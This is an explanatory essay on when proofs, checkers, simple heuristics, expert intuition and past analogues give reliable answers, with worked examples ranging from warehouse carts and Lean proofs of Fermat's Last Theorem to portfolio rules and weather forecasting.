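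These theorems also concern the hardest cases, and many real problems are much easier. For example, a robot can quickly solve any block-stacking problem by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up, though finding the shortest plan may still be hard. Bylander also showed that most planning problems are easy under certain assumptions about how often each kind occurs. Real problems aren't drawn at random from such a distribution, so his result is encouraging but doesn't establish that most of them are easy.

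Some opaque problems are also tractable. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, give exact algorithms for certain problems in which the agent is certain to learn the true state repeatedly, for instance because the system sometimes visibly resets. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, assume much less. Suppose the agent guesses the state from its latest observation alone and has at least a 30% chance of being right, whatever the state. The chance that twenty guesses are all wrong is at most 0.7 to the power 20, which is less than 1 in 1,000. The agent never finds out which guesses were right. But Dobson and colleagues show that, even if most guesses are wrong, an agent with a correct model can keep a compact record of the possibilities and compute a plan as close to the best as it likes, in a time that grows much more slowly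 than exponentially.

Bovy and colleagues proved that planning can remain PSPACE-hard even if the agent sees the true state half the time. This is consistent with Dobson and colleagues' result because the hard problem is computing the exact value of the best plan, and approximating it is easier. Much of the certainty that computational limits rule out is this kind, an exact answer in every case, which people rarely need.

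The hardness of planning is also not in itself a reason to prefer rules of thumb. A heuristic that quickly and correctly decided every planning problem would be an algorithm, so Bylander's theorem applies to it too. Heuristics are useful because they can leave some problems unsolved. A planner may steer its search with learned guesses about which actions are promising, and a plan found this way is as good as one found by trying everything.

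### A proved controller and a glass door

Suppose an engineer has the time and a tractable problem, and proves that a warehouse cart is safe. The cart travels at 2 metres per second. A laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead ten times a second, with an error of at most 10 centimetres. The cart brakes when the reading is 1.5 metres or less, and it needs one metre to stop.

The last reading before the cart brakes is above 1.5 metres, so the obstacle is more than 1.4 metres away at that point. By the next reading, when braking starts, the cart has moved 20 centimetres and the obstacle is still more than 1.2 metres away. The cart stops within one metre, leaving at least 20 centimetres to spare. This proves that it never hits a stationary obstacle.

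Then the company moves to a building with glass doors. The laser beam goes through the glass and bounces off a wall three metres behind it. When the cart is one metre from the door, the reading is four metres. The cart hits the glass at full speed, even though the proof has no mistake in it. The engineer proved that the cart stops if the laser is accurate to 10 centimetres, but she based that assumption on her experience with cardboard boxes and steel shelves. To know whether it would hold in the new building, she had to judge whether the obstacles there were like the old ones in how they reflected the laser.

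She could add an ultrasonic sensor, which detects glass. If each sensor misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both will miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But independence is another assumption about the world, and it would be false if a bent bracket tilted both sensors towards the ceiling.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, nevertheless want guarantees for AI systems whose failure could do great harm. Their proposal combines a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that either proves the system meets the specification within the model or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. They argue that testing cannot give the same assurance, because testers can miss a fault and conditions may change after the test. For example, after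 a self-driving car has covered a million miles safely, other drivers might get used to it and start driving more aggressively around it. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Better materials and lessons from the collapses presumably helped too.

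Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, in reply to the objection that the world is too complex and chaotic to model accurately enough. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in the world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the cart, with ten steps a second and ε at 1 in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of safety is 94% for one minute but less than 3% for one hour. The cart would probably be safe much more often than that, since a bad reading in an empty aisle does no damage, but the engineer could not prove it. To guarantee 99% for an hour, she would need ε to be about 1 in 3.6 million, and she could establish such a figure only by counting failures in buildings like this one.

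Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that this ability would show that accurate models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan to work, while a guarantee of safety has to cover every plan the system might try. A system could also do a lot of harm by trial and error, without an accurate model.

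Their stronger argument is that the objection applies to every approach, since all of them rest on beliefs about the world and a model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Somebody who reads "the laser is accurate to 10 centimetres" in the engineer's list of assumptions may realise that glass is an exception. But that doesn't show that proving things is the best use of the engineer's time. A day of trial runs in the new building would have revealed the problem with the glass door, and no amount of work on the proof would have, because the model contained no glass. Trial runs are much worse than proof, though, at finding a fault that shows up once in a million hours.

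Engineers can also build models that don't rely on impossible predictions. They can assume only that nobody moves faster than some limit, rather than forecast where a worker will walk, and prove that the cart is safe however people move within that limit. The proof then needs much weaker assumptions, though a cart that is ready for every possible movement may stand still most of the time. Safety also gets harder to define as tasks get broader. It is easy to define "does not touch an obstacle", but Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "never gives harmful advice" is hard to define.

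Guarantees are most useful where people can make the world fit the assumptions. The company could put a strip of tape across each glass door at the height of the laser. Similarly, aircraft makers know or control much of a flight controller's environment. Nobody can do the same for the world economy or an ecosystem. Dalrymple and colleagues think people may be unable to model such systems accurately enough by hand. In that case, a machine would have to build the model, for instance by learning it from data, but they warn that many learning methods tend to be confidently wrong in novel situations.

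### Guess first, check afterwards

A guess can sometimes end in certainty. Somebody who wants to split 8,051 into two smaller factors might guess 83 and 97 for no good reason. Multiplying them gives 8,051, which proves the guess right regardless of where it came from. This method, called generate-and-check, needs a checker that is sound, meaning that it never accepts a wrong answer, and fast enough to use on many guesses. The guesser can be very unreliable, as long as it is occasionally right.

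Mathematical proofs are well suited to checking, but for a long time people had to do it, which made it laborious and not quite reliable. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. A prize announced in 1908 for proving it attracted 621 wrong proofs in its first year, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a critical gap, and Wiles needed about a year to repair it.

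In 2026 the AI company Anthropic had dozens of copies of its model Claude write out a version of Wiles's proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses. Anthropic reports that humans sometimes suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, which states the theorem. The copies were unreliable, and in early attempts they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. This doesn't make the finished proof less certain, because Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows.

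Wiles had already proved the theorem. *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, in The Next Web, reports that Kevin Buzzard, who has a grant to formalise the same proof, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the achievement but a great deal about formalisation. The same method also works for new results. Quanta Magazine reports that on 8 September 2026 mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a case in which the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, "blow up", and Lean checked that proof as well. However, the equations treat a fluid as continuous, while water consists of molecules, so the proof gives no reason to expect infinite speeds in real water.

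Even Lean depends on assumptions. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a short proof of a falsehood that Lean 4.33.1 appeared to accept. The proof used a function that extracts part of a text. For a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, while the compiled version returned the whole text. Computing the piece both ways "proved" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

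Lean's kernel, the core that checks the logic, was not at fault. The trick works only for users who also trust the compiler, and anyone can see this extra assumption by having Lean list what a proof depends on. Anthropic's proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't use the trick. A separate program also confirmed that the proof's statement of the theorem matches the one in Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics. This check matters because a valid proof of the wrong statement wouldn't establish the theorem. The result still isn't certain by Klein's strict definition, because the kernel or the hardware could have an undiscovered fault, but it is about as close to certainty as people get.

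A checker that is almost sound can be much less useful than a sound one. Suppose a guesser is right once in 10,000 tries, and a checker accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in 1,000. Out of a million guesses, it will accept 100 right answers and about 1,000 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only a 9% chance of being right. The worse the guesser, the more accurate the checker has to be. Most checks outside mathematics, including software tests, peer review and laboratory tests, sometimes accept wrong answers.

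Planning falls in between. Anybody can check the plan for the three blocks by going through its three moves, but a plan with 10^30 steps would take too long to read. The failure of one plan doesn't show that no plan exists. Checking a plan on paper tests it only against the model, so a route for the cart could pass every check and still lead through a glass door.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between how well AI systems do on tasks with easily verifiable results and how well they do on open-ended ones. In their group's first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. A plausible reason for such a gap is that, without a good checker, agents have no quick way to tell a good idea from a bad one, either in training or in use. But these are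 early results, and the group plans to repeat the tests with newer models.

Open-ended tasks often have checkable parts. In a research paper, a computer can rerun the code and verify the algebra. Experts still have to judge whether the experiment measured the right thing and whether the question was worth asking, and they disagree. Better checkers may leave less to judgement, as Lean did for proofs that once took months to review.

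Checks can't always prevent the harm from a wrong guess. The 621 false proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem wasted some reviewers' time. A doctor who guesses at a treatment often learns whether it was right from what happens to the patient, so a wrong guess can do harm before anyone catches it.

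## When simple rules and trained intuition are reliable

A doctor who can't check a guess before treating a patient needs a way of guessing that is usually right. Economists and psychologists have studied both simple rules that ignore most of the information and intuition developed through long practice. Both work well in some settings and badly in others.

### Settling for good enough

Standard economic theory assumes that people compare all their options and pick the best. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, saw no evidence that anybody does the necessary calculations when a choice is at all complicated. He proposed an alternative, now called satisficing, in which a person decides what would be good enough, looks at the options one at a time, and takes the first that qualifies. Reva Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing”*,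 traces the idea to a book on administration that Simon published in 1947.

One of Simon's examples is a homeowner who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one by one, and she has to accept or refuse each before she sees the next. She can't be sure of getting the best price unless she knows what later buyers will offer. But she can satisfice by accepting the first offer of at least $15,000, which she can recognize without knowing what later offers will be.

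Choosing the minimum price is then the hard part. Suppose one offer in five reaches $15,000 and one in twenty reaches $18,000. The seller will see five offers on average before selling if her minimum is $15,000, and twenty if it is $18,000. If she asks for more than any buyer will pay, she will never sell. People can lower their standard after a run of poor offers, but that takes time, and Simon notes that his procedure doesn't guarantee that a satisfactory option exists.

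Simon also tried the method on two chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ sequences. He looked only for moves that led to a clearly won position and dropped a move once he found a good reply to it, so he had to examine fewer than 100 sequences. This works only for a player who recognises a won position on sight, a skill that Simon later studied in chess masters.

### One good reason

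It is natural to see such shortcuts as a compromise, in which people accept worse answers to save effort. Gigerenzer and Brighton deny that this is always so. They argue that even if information and computation cost nothing, there is often a point beyond which using more of them makes predictions worse. Their main example is a rule called take-the-best, which guesses which of two things is larger, better or more likely. It has three steps:

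1. Rank the available cues by validity. A cue's validity is the share of past comparisons it got right, out of those in which it favoured one side.
2. Look up the most valid cue for both things.
3. If it favours one of them, choose that one and stop. If not, go on to the next cue.

Suppose somebody wants to know whether Dortmund or Bonn has more people. Her first cue is whether a city is the national capital, and her second is whether it has a team in the top football league. Neither city is the capital, so the first cue doesn't help. Dortmund has a team and Bonn doesn't, so she correctly picks Dortmund and ignores everything else she knows about either city. The same cues fail for Leverkusen and Wuppertal, because only Leverkusen has a top-league team but Wuppertal has about twice as many people.

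Researchers compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a statistical method that gives every cue its own weight, on 20 real data sets. One task was to guess which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They fitted each method to one half of the data and tested it on the other. Regression fitted the first half better, but take-the-best predicted the second half better on average, even though it used only 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for regression. Tallying, which counts how many cues favour each side, also predicted better than regression. When the psychologist Robin Dawes presented early results of this kind at conferences, distinguished colleagues told him they were impossible.

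The gaze heuristic, which ball players use to make a catch, works for a different reason. Once the ball is high in the air, the player fixes her gaze on it, starts running, and adjusts her speed to keep the angle of her gaze constant. If the ball is *h* metres above eye level and *d* metres away along the ground, the tangent of that angle is *h*/*d*. Keeping the angle constant makes *d* shrink in proportion to *h*, so the ball reaches her as it falls to eye level. At 45 degrees, for example, a ball 10 metres above eye level is 10 metres away, and a ball 2 metres above eye level is 2 metres away.

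The player doesn't need to know the ball's speed or spin, or the wind. If she can run fast enough to hold the angle of her gaze constant, the geometry effectively guarantees that she will reach the ball. While the ball is still rising, she instead runs so that its image rises at a constant rate. Collins, in *The power of heuristics*, points out that players who use the rule don't run straight to the landing spot, and that a coach who told them to would probably make them worse.

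The player can keep correcting her mistakes until she catches the ball. Someone using the take-the-best rule gets no such feedback before answering, so the rule's success needs another explanation.

### Why leaving information out can help

Suppose many hospitals each study *n* past patients in order to predict how many days a new patient will take to recover. Each hospital has seen different patients, so their predictions differ. Bias is the gap between the average of these predictions and the true expected time. Variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around their own average. Noise is the variation between patients that no method could predict. Together they make up the error:

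expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

A simple rule tends to have more bias because it cannot capture everything that matters, while a flexible rule tends to have more variance because it picks up chance patterns in the patients a hospital happened to see. Leaving out noise, which is the same for both, suppose the simple rule has a bias of 2 days and a variance of 20/*n*, and the flexible rule has no bias and a variance of 200/*n*.

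| Past cases | Simple rule (4 + 20/*n*) | Flexible rule (200/*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 10 |
| 45 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2 |

The two errors are equal when 4 + 20/*n* = 200/*n*, which gives *n* = 45. With fewer cases, a hospital should use the simple rule even if the flexible one costs nothing to run. At 20 cases, the simple rule beats the flexible one, which has too little data to work from, but it is still much worse than knowing exactly how recovery works, which would give an error of 0 in every row.

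Real data often show the same pattern. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures in London. More flexible curves matched the samples more closely, but a fairly simple curve was best at predicting the temperature on other days. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) found that take-the-best predicted house prices better than regression after 20 training cases but worse after 100. More complex methods don't always overtake simple ones within the available data, though. For city populations, take-the-best stayed ahead of several machine-learning methods at every sample size researchers tried.

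Parpart and colleagues nevertheless reject the conclusion that ignoring information is good in itself. They prove that a Bayesian learner, which combines prior expectations with data, reduces to tallying when its prior expectation that all cues matter equally is too strong for any data to shift. Ordinary regression is close to the opposite extreme, with hardly any prior expectations. They then built models between the two, which use all the data but limit its influence. On all 20 datasets that had made simple rules famous, one of these intermediate models did best, whatever the number of training cases.

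To see why, suppose one of the hospitals with 20 past cases averages its two predictions, giving the simple rule twice the weight of the flexible one. If their chance errors are independent, the expected squared error is (2/3)² × 5 + (1/3)² × 10, or about 3.3, lower than for either rule alone. The gain would be smaller in practice because the hospital derives both rules from the same patients.

This is a good answer to Gigerenzer and Brighton's claim that minds would gain nothing from more complex strategies even if these took no extra effort. It weakens the practical case for heuristics less, because the intermediate models work well only if someone sets the prior to the right strength, which varies by dataset. A person without the data or time to find that strength may do nearly as well by counting cues.

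### Dividing money equally

The best-known contest between a simple rule and sophisticated rivals is about investment. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how an investor should divide her money to best balance return and risk, if she knows each asset's average return and how the returns vary together. But when he invested for his own retirement, he split his money 50-50. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, quotes him as saying he would feel stupid if the stock market soared without him or crashed with him in it.

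DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, compared splitting money equally among *N* assets with using 14 optimising models. Their data were seven sets of monthly returns, on assets such as industry sectors and national stock markets. For each model, they used the previous 120 months of returns to set a portfolio, then recorded its return in the following month. They repeated this one month at a time until the data ran out. Their main measure was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe asset divided by the volatility of that extra return.

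None of the 14 portfolio models consistently beat dividing money equally among assets. For sectors of the US stock market, Markowitz's method would have had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 if it had used the whole record in hindsight. When it used only the previous 120 months, its ratio was 0.08, compared with 0.19 for equal division. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) notes that equal division can beat an estimated optimum and still be far from the true one.

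DeMiguel and colleagues explain the failure by showing how a small error in an estimate can cause a huge error in the portfolio. In their example, two assets each return 8% a year on average, with the same volatility and a correlation of 0.99, so the best split is half and half. An investor who mistakenly estimates 9% for the first and follows Markowitz's formula would put 635% of her money into it and bet 535% against the other.

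They also worked out how much data the method needs. If the investor has to estimate only the average returns, it beats equal division on average once the number of months exceeds

*N* / (*S*² − *E*²)

where *S* is the Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio and *E* that of equal division. This is the bias-variance argument again. The difference *S*² − *E*² reflects what an investor loses by treating all assets alike, and *N* divided by the number of months reflects what she loses through errors in estimation.

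With 25 assets and ratios of 0.15 and 0.12, roughly those of the US stock market, the formula gives about 3,090 months. The fuller calculation, in which the investor must also estimate how the returns vary together, gives more than 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and more than 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. The published version, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), has similar figures. The 500-year figure depends on equal division being nearly as good as the best portfolio, though people often quote it as a general fact about optimisation. If the ratios were 0.40 and 0.20, the formula would require 208 months for 25 assets.

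Critics say the test was unfair to the optimisers. Collins cites Kritzman, Page and Turkington, who point out that an investor relying on the previous five years in February 2009 would have expected US shares to lose money while bonds gained about 3%. No sensible investor expects shares to be riskier than bonds and also return less. The three found that optimised portfolios won when they used longer histories, or even made-up but plausible expectations. But Collins also cites work by Hsu and colleagues suggesting that most reported victories for optimisation come from data snooping, in which researchers try many methods on the same history and report the ones that did well.

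Newer evidence is mixed. *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the test with data up to 2023. Again, no strategy won on every dataset and measure, though more of them won on some. Markowitz's plain method scored 0.42 against 0.19 for equal division on one dataset, and 0.06 against 0.22 on another. In *Multi-period Value-at-Risk Constrained Portfolio Optimization via DC Programming* (2026), optimised portfolios had higher Sharpe ratios than equal division on NASDAQ data and lower ones on the S&P 500.

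Theory explains some of this variation. *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive, and How to Beat It* (Yuan and Zhou, 2023) proves that equal division approaches the best possible portfolio as the number of assets grows, if one common factor drives all the returns and the remaining risks average out. It also finds that mixing equal division with an estimated portfolio does better when there are few assets and a lot of data. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies the similar problem of combining 13 forecasts of US stock returns. A blend close to equal weights beat both equal weights and fully estimated ones when forecasting one month ahead, but estimated weights did best one or two years ahead.

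Equal division also requires deciding what to divide the money among. An investor with two bond funds and three stock funds puts 60% of her money in stocks if she divides it equally among the five funds, but 50% if she first splits it equally between bonds and stocks. The difference could be much larger with a longer list of funds, and the rule doesn't specify which funds to include.

### Patterns on a chessboard

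Experts often can't state the rule they are using. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Simon showed chess positions to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. In positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly on the first try, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the beginner.

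The master recognised groups of pieces that he had met many times before, rather than having an unusually good memory in general. Random boards contain few of those groups. The original experiment tested only three players, and later experiments found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards. It also measured memory, not the quality of moves. Still, it shows how narrow a trained skill can be, since most of the master's advantage disappeared when the arrangement was unfamiliar, even though the pieces and rules were the same.

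Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors in judgement, while Gary Klein studied experts such as firefighters who make good decisions quickly. In 2009 they wrote a paper together about when to trust expert intuition. According to Commoncog's *Heuristics Are OK*, they agreed on two conditions. The environment must offer regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn them, which requires adequate feedback. They thought chess, medicine and firefighting meet these conditions, but stock picking and political forecasting do not.

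Cues can be regular without being certain. A poker player can lose with a strong hand, but the odds stay the same from game to game, so Kahneman and Klein count poker as regular. Its feedback is poorer, because a player who wins when everybody else folds may never find out whether she played the hand well. Feedback also varies within a profession. An anaesthetist sees within minutes how a patient responds to a drug, while a radiologist may never hear whether a shadow on a scan was a tumour. Both may feel equally confident, but Kahneman and Klein warn that such confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is right.

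The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if its feedback teaches people the right lessons, and wicked if it misleads them. In *Educating Intuition* (2001) he retells the story of a New York physician in the early 20th century who was famous for detecting typhoid before clear symptoms appeared. The physician felt his patients' tongues, predicted that some would develop typhoid, and was usually right. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease. He got plenty of feedback, and his predictions may have been well calibrated, but he was wrong about why they came true.

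Missing feedback can also mislead. A laboratory that files a negative GeneXpert result and never retests the sample cannot learn which of its negatives were false, so its record looks more accurate than it is. A kind environment also prepares people only for similar environments, as the South African pedestrian discovered abroad.

### Choosing the rule

Whether simple rules and intuition work depends on the environment, so a critic can say that they don't replace knowledge at all, because somebody has to know which rule fits. The hospitals should use the simple rule when they have fewer than 45 cases, but somebody had to know both variances and the size of the bias to calculate that number. And if the bias is always 2 days in the same direction, anybody who knows that can subtract it to get a better rule.

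Fit is also hard to judge by inspection. Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed two artificial environments in which take-the-best had no bias, and compared it with a version that orders the cues more carefully. Take-the-best performed better in one environment and worse in the other, purely because of variance. Knowing that a rule suited a problem's structure was not enough to predict whether it would outperform the other.

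Choosing a rule takes much less knowledge than solving the problem. Simple rules tend to do well when data are scarce and noisy, and people can often tell when that is the case. An investor with 50 funds and ten years of records can suspect that her estimates of their average returns are poor without knowing the true averages. People can also compare rules on cases they have set aside. A hospital with 40 past patients could fit two rules to 20 of them and see which better predicts the other 20, though with so few patients it might pick the wrong rule by chance.

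People often don't choose between heuristics, because what they remember limits which ones they can use. Gigerenzer and Brighton imagine a visitor to Wimbledon in 2003 who wants to bet on the match between Andy Roddick and Tommy Robredo. If she has heard only of Roddick, she can bet on the name she recognises. If she has heard of both but knows nothing else, she can bet on the name that came to mind faster. She can use take-the-best only if she knows some facts about the players. Roddick won, and name recognition predicted the results of Wimbledon matches in 2003 and 2005 at least as well as the official rankings did.

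People also rely less on a rule when it works less well. Recognising the name of a Swiss city is a good cue to its population (86% validity) but barely better than chance for judging its distance from the town of Interlaken (51%). In one experiment, 89% of participants relied on recognition to judge population, but more than half (54%) still relied on it to judge distance.

Feedback can do some of this adjusting. On one theory, people become more likely to use a heuristic after it succeeds. Learning this way can be slow. In one study, participants had 60 trials to learn the order of four cues with validities of 80%, 75%, 70% and 69%, and only three out of 16 searched in that order. Gigerenzer and Brighton reply that the last two cues differ on only one trial in 100, so nobody could have learned the order in 60. But people outside the laboratory also have to learn from limited experience.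 Ranking mistakes matter least for the cues that are hardest to rank, because their validities are so close.

Evolution can fit a rule to an environment without the animals that use it understanding why it works. Some ants measure a possible nest by running around inside it for a fixed time while leaving a scent trail, then returning later to run a different path. The more often an ant crosses its old trail, the smaller the nest. In one experiment, ants crossed the trail 1.96 times as often in a nest half the size, close to the factor of two that geometry predicts. Ants with worse rules presumably chose worse nests and left fewer descendants.

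A rule can fit an environment because past failures have removed the rules that didn't, which answers the critic's claim that somebody must know which rule fits. But this process works only for environments where those failures have already happened. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which for millions of years was the sea. On beaches lit by hotels, many now crawl inland and die. Learning from feedback is much faster than evolution, but it still requires mistakes, and the first mistake in a new environment may be fatal.

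One rule for new tasks is to look up cues until two of them favour the same option, and then choose it. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that this works well when cues are easy to look up and nobody knows which are the most valid. For example, if three cues are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the rule is right 78% of the time, without any ranking of the cues. The rule still depends on the cues pointing the right way. If the new environment has reversed them, so that each is right only 30% of the time, the rule is right 22% of the time. Its user can discover this only from the outcomes.

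## How far past cases can guide new ones

The rules that hospitals and investors use reduce many past cases to a few numbers. People can also keep the cases themselves, look for the one most like the present, and expect events to take the same course. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell saw the difficulty with this in the 19th century. He thought that knowing the same causes have the same effects was of little use in a world where "the same antecedents never again concur, and nothing ever happens twice".

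Anyone who predicts from the past therefore needs a stronger assumption, that similar causes have similar effects, which is true only of some things. A ball released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, but two balls released a millimetre apart on a ridge may roll down opposite sides. *The prediction of future from the past* (Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues, 2012) quotes Maxwell's warning and notes that weather forecasters nevertheless relied on their memory of similar past patterns until the First World War.

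### The method of analogues

In the 1960s Lorenz turned the forecasters' habit into a procedure, now called the method of analogues:

1. Describe the present state as a list of numbers, such as the air pressure at many places.
2. Search the records for a past state that differs from it by no more than some tolerance, ε.
3. Forecast that whatever followed then will follow now.

The match has to come from a separate occasion, since yesterday's weather resembles today's mainly because it has had little time to change. The remaining mismatch acts like an error in measuring the present, so in a chaotic system even a good analogue can be used to predict only a limited time ahead. But Lorenz found that the search for a good analogue usually fails. *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances* (Platzer, Yiou and colleagues, 2021) describes his 1969 attempt, which used five years of twice-daily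 weather maps covering about 1,000 points across the Northern Hemisphere at three levels of the atmosphere. Among these roughly 3,650 maps he found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones".

Kac's lemma, which the mathematician Mark Kac proved in 1947, gives an idea of how many maps were needed. It applies to systems that spend a fixed share of their time in each condition over the long run. If such a system spends one day in 1,000 in some condition, its visits to that condition are 1,000 days apart on average.

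Suppose the state of a system depends on *D* independent factors, each of which wanders evenly over a range *L*. Any one factor is within a given slice of width ε for a share ε/*L* of the time. All *D* factors are in the right slices together for a share (ε/*L*)^*D* of the time. By Kac's lemma, the average wait for a match is one divided by that share, so a forecaster needs about

(*L*/ε)^*D*

records. With one record a day, this gives the following waits.

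| Independent factors (*D*) | Tolerance of 10% of the range | Tolerance of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 days | 125 days |
| 5 | 270 years | 9 years |
| 10 | 27 million years | 27,000 years |

The atmosphere has far more than ten factors. The meteorologist Huug van den Dool calculated in 1994 that people would have to wait about 10³⁰ years to find two weather patterns that match across the Northern Hemisphere to within observational error, according to *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case* (2014). The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. At a tolerance of 10%, 33 independent factors would be enough to make the wait about 10³⁰ years.

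Cecconi and colleagues show that the formula holds even without chaos, in perfectly regular systems. *Contraction versus Recurrence* (2026) credits them with making the point fully explicit. Suppose somebody takes a photograph every second of ten swinging pendulums whose periods are unrelated. She would wait about 300 years for a photograph that matches the first to within a tenth of a cycle on every pendulum. But if she realises one small fact about how the system works, that the pendulums don't affect one another, she can time each of them for an hour and calculate where all ten will be an hour later, without waiting for a match.

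*D* can be smaller than the number of variables a forecaster measures, because some of them may move together. Cecconi and colleagues simulated two versions of a toy atmosphere, one with 20 variables and one with 21. The first behaved as if it had 6.6 independent factors and the second 3.1. *D* need not be a whole number, since it measures how quickly matches become rarer as the tolerance shrinks. By the formula, a match to within 10% takes about four million records in the first version and 1,300 in the second. More variables usually mean more independent factors, and Cecconi and colleagues chose this pair because it is an exception.

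The closest precedent means much less in a system with many factors, because dozens of other past cases will be almost as close, and they may have ended differently. According to a formula that Platzer and colleagues derive, if a system has three factors, the 30th-best match in a large library of past cases is on average about three and a half times as far from the present situation as the best one. With 30 factors, it is only about 14% farther.

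### Why tides are easier than weather

Predicting tides from past records has worked well since the 19th century. The equations for tides were already known then, but solving them required details of the coast and the sea floor that nobody had. Lord Kelvin and George Darwin instead treated the water level in a port as the sum of 10 or 20 regular waves. The Moon and the Sun drive the tides, so they took the period of each wave from astronomy and worked out its size and timing from the port's own records. Machines made of gears and pulleys added up the waves until digital computers replaced them about half a century ago.

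The sea has an enormous number of factors, down to the smallest eddy, but Cecconi and colleagues cite analyses of tidal records that found only three or four effective factors in the water level. With four factors and a tolerance of 10%, a forecaster needs about 10,000 records, or 14 months of hourly readings. *Prediction and Inference* (2024) calls Kelvin and Darwin very smart "but also rather lucky". They also had help from a partial model, since they took the wave periods from astronomy rather than searching the records for a matching day.

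How far past cases can guide a forecast depends on the question as well as the system. A coarser question needs fewer records and can often be answered further ahead. A harbour master, for example, needs to know the water's depth but not its eddies. Cecconi and colleagues simulated a system in which five large, slow variables were each tied to ten small, fast ones. Matching everything closely involved about ten independent factors. When they accepted mismatches larger than the fast variables, only about three factors remained, so they could find useful analogues for the slow variables. Errors in the slow variables should also grow more slowly, which would extend the forecast.

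Platzer and colleagues report that weather and climate forecasters now usually simplify the description of the weather as much as possible before searching for past analogues, and use a few dozen analogues instead of one. Other forecasters have enlarged the set of cases they search. Acosta Navarro, Aranyossy and colleagues searched climate simulations for analogues and used them to forecast air temperatures with some skill from a season to several years ahead. The simulations supply many more years than the records do, but those years are only as realistic as the simulator's physics.

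If no past case is close enough, a forecaster can build one. The NOAA Climate Prediction Center's *CPC Constructed Analogue (CA) Statistical Model* describes a method that blends past patterns of sea temperature until the mixture resembles the present more closely than any single year does. The forecaster then blends what followed those years in the same proportions. This works if effects add up in proportion to their causes. It would fail for the ball on the ridge, because blending a case where the ball rolled left with one where it rolled right would produce a forecast that the ball stays on top.

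Cecconi and colleagues thought that any method that relies on records alone, with no guess about the underlying laws, needs an exponentially growing amount of data. AI weather models forecast well after learning from only a few decades of records. They probably do this by learning how neighbouring patches of air affect one another, and close matches for small patches are common. Focusing on neighbouring patches is itself a guess about the underlying laws, although a very general one.

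The second step in the argument against heuristics was that matches are rare in complex environments. By the formula, how rare they are depends greatly on how many factors have to match. To use a past case, people therefore have to work out which similarities matter, and experiments suggest that they are not very good at it.

### Noticing the right likeness

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a puzzle about a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. At most about one person in ten thinks of this without help.

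In one experiment, students memorised three stories, supposedly as a test of memory, and then tried the puzzle. Two of the stories were irrelevant. In the third, a general wants to capture a fortress, but mines on each of the many roads to it will explode if a large force passes. He divides his army into small groups, sends each down a different road, and attacks with all of them at once. When the instructions mentioned that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students (92%) solved the puzzle. Without that hint, only three of 15 (20%) did, and Gick and Holyoak suspected that just one of the three had used the general's story.

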